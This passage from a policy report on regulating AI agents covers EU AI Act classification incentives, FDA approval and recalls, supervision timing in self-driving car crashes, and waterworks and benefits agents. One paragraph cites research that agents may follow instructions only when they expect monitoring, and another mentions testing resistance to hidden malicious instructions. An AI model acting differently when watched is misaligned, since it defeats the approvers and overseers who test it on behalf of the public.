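| Same firm, quality system already in place | €14,500 | €300,000 | 5% |
| Company with €2 billion turnover, starting from nothing | €216,000 | €60 million | 0.4% |

The second row uses the top of the Commission's cost estimate for an average high-risk system, excluding the cost of setting up quality management. The difference between the first two rows shows how much the threshold depends on which costs a firm has already paid. The third row probably understates a large company's costs, but even ten times the amount would raise the threshold only to 3.6%.

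The formula slightly overstates the appeal of under-classifying, because a firm that gets caught has to comply anyway. The firm saves C only if it isn't caught, so the threshold becomes C/(C + F), or 42% for the first firm. But Article 80 requires the authority to establish that the firm meant to circumvent the rules. If the authority can prove intent in only half the cases, the expected fine halves and the threshold rises to 59%.

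Reputation and liability usually discourage a firm from hiding its product's status. Employers may drop a supplier that did so, and rejected applicants may sue. If exposure costs the small firm another €1 million in lost sales and claims, its threshold falls from 42% to 14%. A firm that sells to public bodies has more to lose than one with thousands of small customers who never check.

In New York, the risk of being sued can also discourage employers from complying. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Since a published audit with poor ratios could help a plaintiff, a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer that it is less risky not to publish one.

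Raising fines wouldn't solve the problem for small firms. At a 10% chance of detection, removing the first firm's gain would take a fine of nine times its compliance cost, which is about €1.9 million, or almost a fifth of its turnover. Reducing the cost of compliance is more realistic, and the 2026 amendment does some of this by letting smaller firms simplify their documentation and parts of their quality management.

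### Remedies and their costs

A presumption would place an agent in the highest-risk class until the firm gives reasons to take it out. OMB's memos do this for a list of government uses, which agencies can exclude only through a documented decision. Under a similar rule in New York, every large employer hiring in the city would have had to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool, and anyone could have reported a missing page as a breach. The objection is that providers of harmless agents would have to meet the full duties while they argued for removal from the class. A provider might need only an hour or two to write a statement about a tool that removes duplicate CVs, but then wait months for a regulator to accept it. Letting the statement take effect immediately, subject to later challenge, would avoid most of that delay.

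Advance rulings help firms that don't know which class their agent belongs in. South Korea's science ministry already gives them, and in the United States a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to classify a medical device, with an answer due within 60 days. Under the amended AI Act, national authorities may give guidance and advice but don't have to issue a binding decision. Two months is a long wait for a software firm, and the regulator needs staff who understand agents. Firms that expect an unwelcome answer won't ask. A ruling would also have to lapse when the agent's tools or task changed, which could happen within a week for an office agent.

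Outside classification takes the decision away from the firm, but it is the slowest remedy. Suppose providers submit 2,000 agents a year and assessors can handle 1,500. After two years, 1,000 agents would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait eight months. The assessor's independence also depends on who pays. New York employers hire their own auditors, and under the EU's amended rules, providers pay the assessment body directly even when it acts on the Commission's behalf. Assessors would depend less on providers if an authority chose the assessor and collected the fee. Outside classification is easiest to justify for agents that might need a licence, since an authority would have to examine those anyway.

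Publishing reasons costs the least and causes almost no delay. It lets competitors, unions, journalists and rejected applicants look for mistakes, which raises p without adding inspectors. Firms object that reasons can reveal trade secrets or give opponents evidence for a lawsuit, and fear of lawsuits may lead them to give reasons too vague to check. *Null Compliance* points out that no US federal body has promised protection to employers that publish audits under a local law. Limited protection that covers the act of publishing, but not the discrimination itself, might produce franker statements. The EU could start by restoring the summary it deleted in July, and by requiring one from any provider that sells software to personnel departments or welfare offices and denies that the software has a listed use.

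## Do prior approval and live supervision prevent the harm?

Classifying an agent correctly protects people only if the duties attached to its class reduce the harm. Few rules yet require approval or live supervision specifically for AI agents, so the best evidence comes from medicine and driving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI before sale. Self-driving cars need permits in some places, and the companies that operate them employ people to watch or assist the cars.

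### What an approver can test

A tester can learn a good deal about the benefits agent before launch. They can check which records it can change, cut its network connection to see whether payments continue, hide a malicious instruction in an application, and run the agent on old cases that experienced caseworkers have already decided. The first two tests give fairly definite results. The other two only sample the agent's behaviour, and an agent that resists one malicious instruction may still follow another.

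The accuracy figure that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires from providers can mislead even when every case has an agreed answer. Suppose caseworkers have decided 10,000 old cases and stopped the benefit in 400 of them. A program that never stops a benefit agrees with them 96% of the time. An agent that correctly stops 390 benefits and wrongly stops another 200 agrees 97.9% of the time, yet about a third of the families it cuts off are entitled to the money. An approver would need to see the rate of wrongful stops separately, preferably for each group of claimants.

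Open-ended tasks often have no agreed answer, and the Act's other measures only partly make up for this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it shares their weaknesses. They think robustness, meaning stable behaviour under changing conditions, suits agents best. But the Act ties robustness mainly to technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. Those remedies do little to prevent harm from software that runs as designed, like the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that ended up colluding to raise margins.

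Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring but not otherwise. Tests that use real past cases in their ordinary format are harder to recognise than tests that use invented ones, but an approver would still want to check the agent's first weeks of real work.

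### When the agent changes after approval

A new model version, an added tool or a rewritten instruction can make an approval outdated. Requiring a new approval for every change would delay fixes for known faults, but if changes never needed approval, the original one would become meaningless within months.

The FDA approves some device changes in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the agency accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In the FDA's 2024 version, the testing part covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users.

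Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has already been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version had to do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

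A plan for the benefits agent could work similarly. The provider might be allowed to install a new model version if it passed a test on cases the provider had never seen. If the test covered 3,000 entitled families and the agent wrongly stopped benefits for none of them, the 3/T rule would put the rate of wrongful stops below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The authority would need fresh cases for each update, because a provider that learns which cases its agent failed can tune the next version to them. A new power, such as taking money from wages, would need a new approval. Changes by the welfare office to the standing instructions would also need one, unless the plan named the parts the office may edit.

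Few manufacturers used these plans at first. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. The median review took 162 days. If an agent provider's supplier released a new model every three months, the provider would fall further behind with each full review, so approval probably can't work without change plans.

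### Recalls of AI medical devices

How well prior approval prevents harm depends on the evidence the approver demands, as FDA review shows. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. It doesn't require a prospective trial of whether the new device works in patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

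In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

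The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors' pressure for fast launches might explain the result for publicly traded companies, but they didn't test that. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

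A follow-up study by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found weaker evidence for clinical testing. It covered 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). The simple comparison again favoured testing, with recalls for 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. But the strongest predictor of recall was whether a device combined software with hardware. Other things equal, such devices had more than four times the recall rate of standalone software. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

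Neither study included products sold without any review, so they don't show how many failures the FDA prevented. They do give some reason to demand better evidence and to watch new products closely in their first year. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, and this approach would suit agents well. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. A doctor may eventually discover a missed tumour, but a welfare office may never learn that it wrongly refused a family benefits.

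### How many seconds does a supervisor have?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

n + d + f < h,

where n is the time needed to notice the problem, d the time to decide and act, f the time the system needs to reach a safe state, and h the time from the first sign of trouble to the harm.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the employee behind the wheel to intervene. The employee was looking at her phone, and the first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

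The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second. Braking hard, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop, and a driver takes perhaps 1.5 seconds to react. The employee therefore had to see Herzberg at least 2.9 seconds before the impact to stop in time. An attentive driver might have managed that, but one who waited for the warning could not have stopped in time. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. It criticised Arizona for having no proper approval process for such tests. But Uber held a California testing permit at the time, so a permit alone might not have saved Herzberg.

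UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, allows more time. The system normally has to give the driver ten seconds to take over before it starts bringing the car to a stop. That works for a planned handover, such as at the end of a motorway, but the car still has to handle a sudden emergency alone.

### Permits and remote staff for driverless cars

Stopping can also cause harm. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and carried out its normal fallback, which was to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet, and nobody at Cruise's remote centre stopped it in time.

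In August, a California commission had allowed Cruise to expand its paid driverless service. On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said Cruise had not told it about the dragging. The permit system did not prevent the injury, but it let the state take the fleet off the road without waiting for a lawsuit. An authority can act faster if the company has to hand over its complete records after an accident.

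In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants respond when a car's software flags a situation it can't resolve, but unlike a safety driver, they don't steer the car or watch every journey. That arrangement is reasonable only if the car can brake by itself and wait safely for a response.

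Waymo reports that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, over 96 million driverless miles through June 2025. The company collected the crash data itself, though it publishes its methods. The distance is also too short to establish how the cars compare on deaths, which would take 275 million miles even if there were no deaths. The permits probably don't explain the results, because Waymo reports large reductions in both Phoenix and San Francisco, and Arizona's rules are much lighter than California's.

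In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported more cases after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. No remote assistant could have reacted as fast as the car, which Waymo said had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact.

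Reed and colleagues caution that it is hard to generalize from rules for physical systems such as self-driving vehicles, because the rules are so specific to one activity. A crash rate, for example, is not evidence about welfare decisions. But the timing problem also applies to other systems, because every supervisor needs enough time and a safe state to switch to.

### The waterworks agent has both fast and slow failures

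Some failures at a waterworks take seconds. If the agent shuts a valve too fast, the moving water stops abruptly and sends a pressure wave along the pipe. The rise in pressure is roughly

Δp = ρ × a × Δv,

where ρ is the density of water, a the speed of the wave and Δv the change in the water's speed. With a wave speed of 1,000 metres a second and water moving at 1.5 metres a second, the rise is 15 bar, enough to burst a weak main. In a pipe 2 kilometres long, the wave travels to the far end and back in four seconds, and any closure faster than that produces the full surge. An operator watching a screen can't prevent it. A valve that physically can't close so fast will, and an approver can test the valve before launch.

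Dosing errors usually leave more time to correct them. In February 2021, a water plant operator in Oldsmar, Florida, noticed that the setting for sodium hydroxide had jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and he changed it back at once. Officials first blamed a hacker, though a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. The local sheriff estimated that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach anyone, and other checks would probably have caught the problem before then.

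Suppose the waterworks agent lets the chlorine run low, and treated water spends two hours in a tank before it reaches the first home. An alarm goes off after 5 minutes, the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to respond, and switching to another controller takes 5. That adds up to 40 minutes, well under two hours. But if the alarm shares a faulty sensor with the agent, nobody may notice until a laboratory tests the next day's sample.

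Gardhouse and colleagues warn that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents, because somebody has to specify the trigger in advance and the system needs a safe state to return to. A waterworks can meet both conditions better than most workplaces. The chlorine level is an obvious trigger, and a simple controller with a fixed dose can take over while stored water keeps up the pressure. Switching off the pumps would be a poor fallback, because contaminated groundwater can seep into pipes that lose pressure.

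The utility also has to install these safeguards. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers must design a high-risk system for human oversight and specify measures for deployers, but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out those measures. A reviewer who assessed only the agent before approving it could miss an alarm that nobody had connected.

### The benefits agent leaves time but hides the harm

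If the benefits agent stops a payment on the 3rd of the month and the money is due on the 28th, the office has 25 days to correct a mistake. Noticing the mistake could take longer than that, because a caseworker may find each wrongful stop plausible, much as reviewers in the hiring experiments went along with biased advice.

Monitoring the totals would catch some faults. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases a day and normally stops benefits in 4% of them. The daily number of stops will average 40, with a standard deviation of about 6, so an office might investigate any day with 59 or more. If a fault doubled the number to 80, the office would almost certainly investigate on the first day. If a fault wrongly cut off ten more families a day, the chance of an investigation on any given day would be only about 11%. The office would take nine days on average to notice, and by then some 90 families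 would have lost their benefit. A fault that cut off ten eligible families a day and let through ten ineligible ones might never trigger an investigation, because the total would stay the same.

The family is better able to spot a mistake, because it knows whether it earned the money that the agent found. American law already relies on this knowledge. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. An office could similarly have the agent send the family its reasons and wait two weeks before stopping payments. The office would pay some people for longer than it should. Families that couldn't understand the letter or were afraid to reply would still lose their payments, so a caseworker would have to contact those who didn't answer.

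### Who would do the assessing?

Approval also needs assessors and standards for them to assess against. Only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026. It helps an assessor judge how a company organises its work, but not whether the company's agent wrongly stops someone's benefits.

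Even a finished standard may leave the hardest decision to the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe metrics and methods but not to set a threshold that a system must reach before sale. They also point out that most members of the committee writing the standards come from industry. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about that work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

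In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council made the Commission's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment that the high-risk systems it supervises need before sale. These are mainly systems built on their provider's own model or built into a very large online platform. Biometrics is the only use in Annex III that involves outside assessment, so the new role covers little more than biometric systems from a few large companies, and the Commission must hand the testing to notified bodies. None of the four test agents would need an outside assessment.

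The missing standards also increase the demand for assessors, because providers of biometric systems can't assess themselves without those standards. To avoid a shortage of assessors for AI in products, the European Parliament and Council let bodies already authorised under certain product laws assess the AI as well, if they meet some of the AI Act's requirements. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. However, a body with decades of experience testing lifts may know very little about language models.

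Few staff are available for a task this large. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people in units that don't enforce the Act. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models mostly for dangers from agents, had 30. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit alone. Licensing every listed use would far exceed this capacity, but licensing a few hundred systems a year might be manageable if assessors could reuse the same tests.

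### Which duty suits which agent

The case for requiring both approval and live supervision is strongest for the waterworks agent. An approver can physically test the valve limits, the independent alarm and the backup controller, and an engineer on call has time to deal with a dosing error. Neither requirement would achieve much at a plant without those devices.

For the benefits agent, approval is worth having if it includes sealed cases, a separate limit on wrongful stops and a plan for updates. Supervision should consist of a delay before each stop, contact with the family and a daily check of the totals. A caseworker who only watches the agent's decisions would add little. No government has published a trial of this combination, so an approval should expire after a year unless the office can show good results.

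A check before sale is useful because a tester could run the hiring agent on matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. A full licence is harder to justify, because each employer's vacancies and instructions can change the outcome. Live supervision would help little, since there is rarely a moment when stopping the agent would prevent the harm. Regularly comparing the results for men and women is more likely to detect that harm.

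The evidence doesn't support requiring prior approval or live supervision for the office agent as a whole. The agent has no fixed job to test before approval, and pausing it before large payments and permanent deletions would prevent more harm than constant supervision, at a lower cost. If a customer connects the agent to a pump or lets it decide on benefits, that deployment should meet the same requirements as an agent built for that job.
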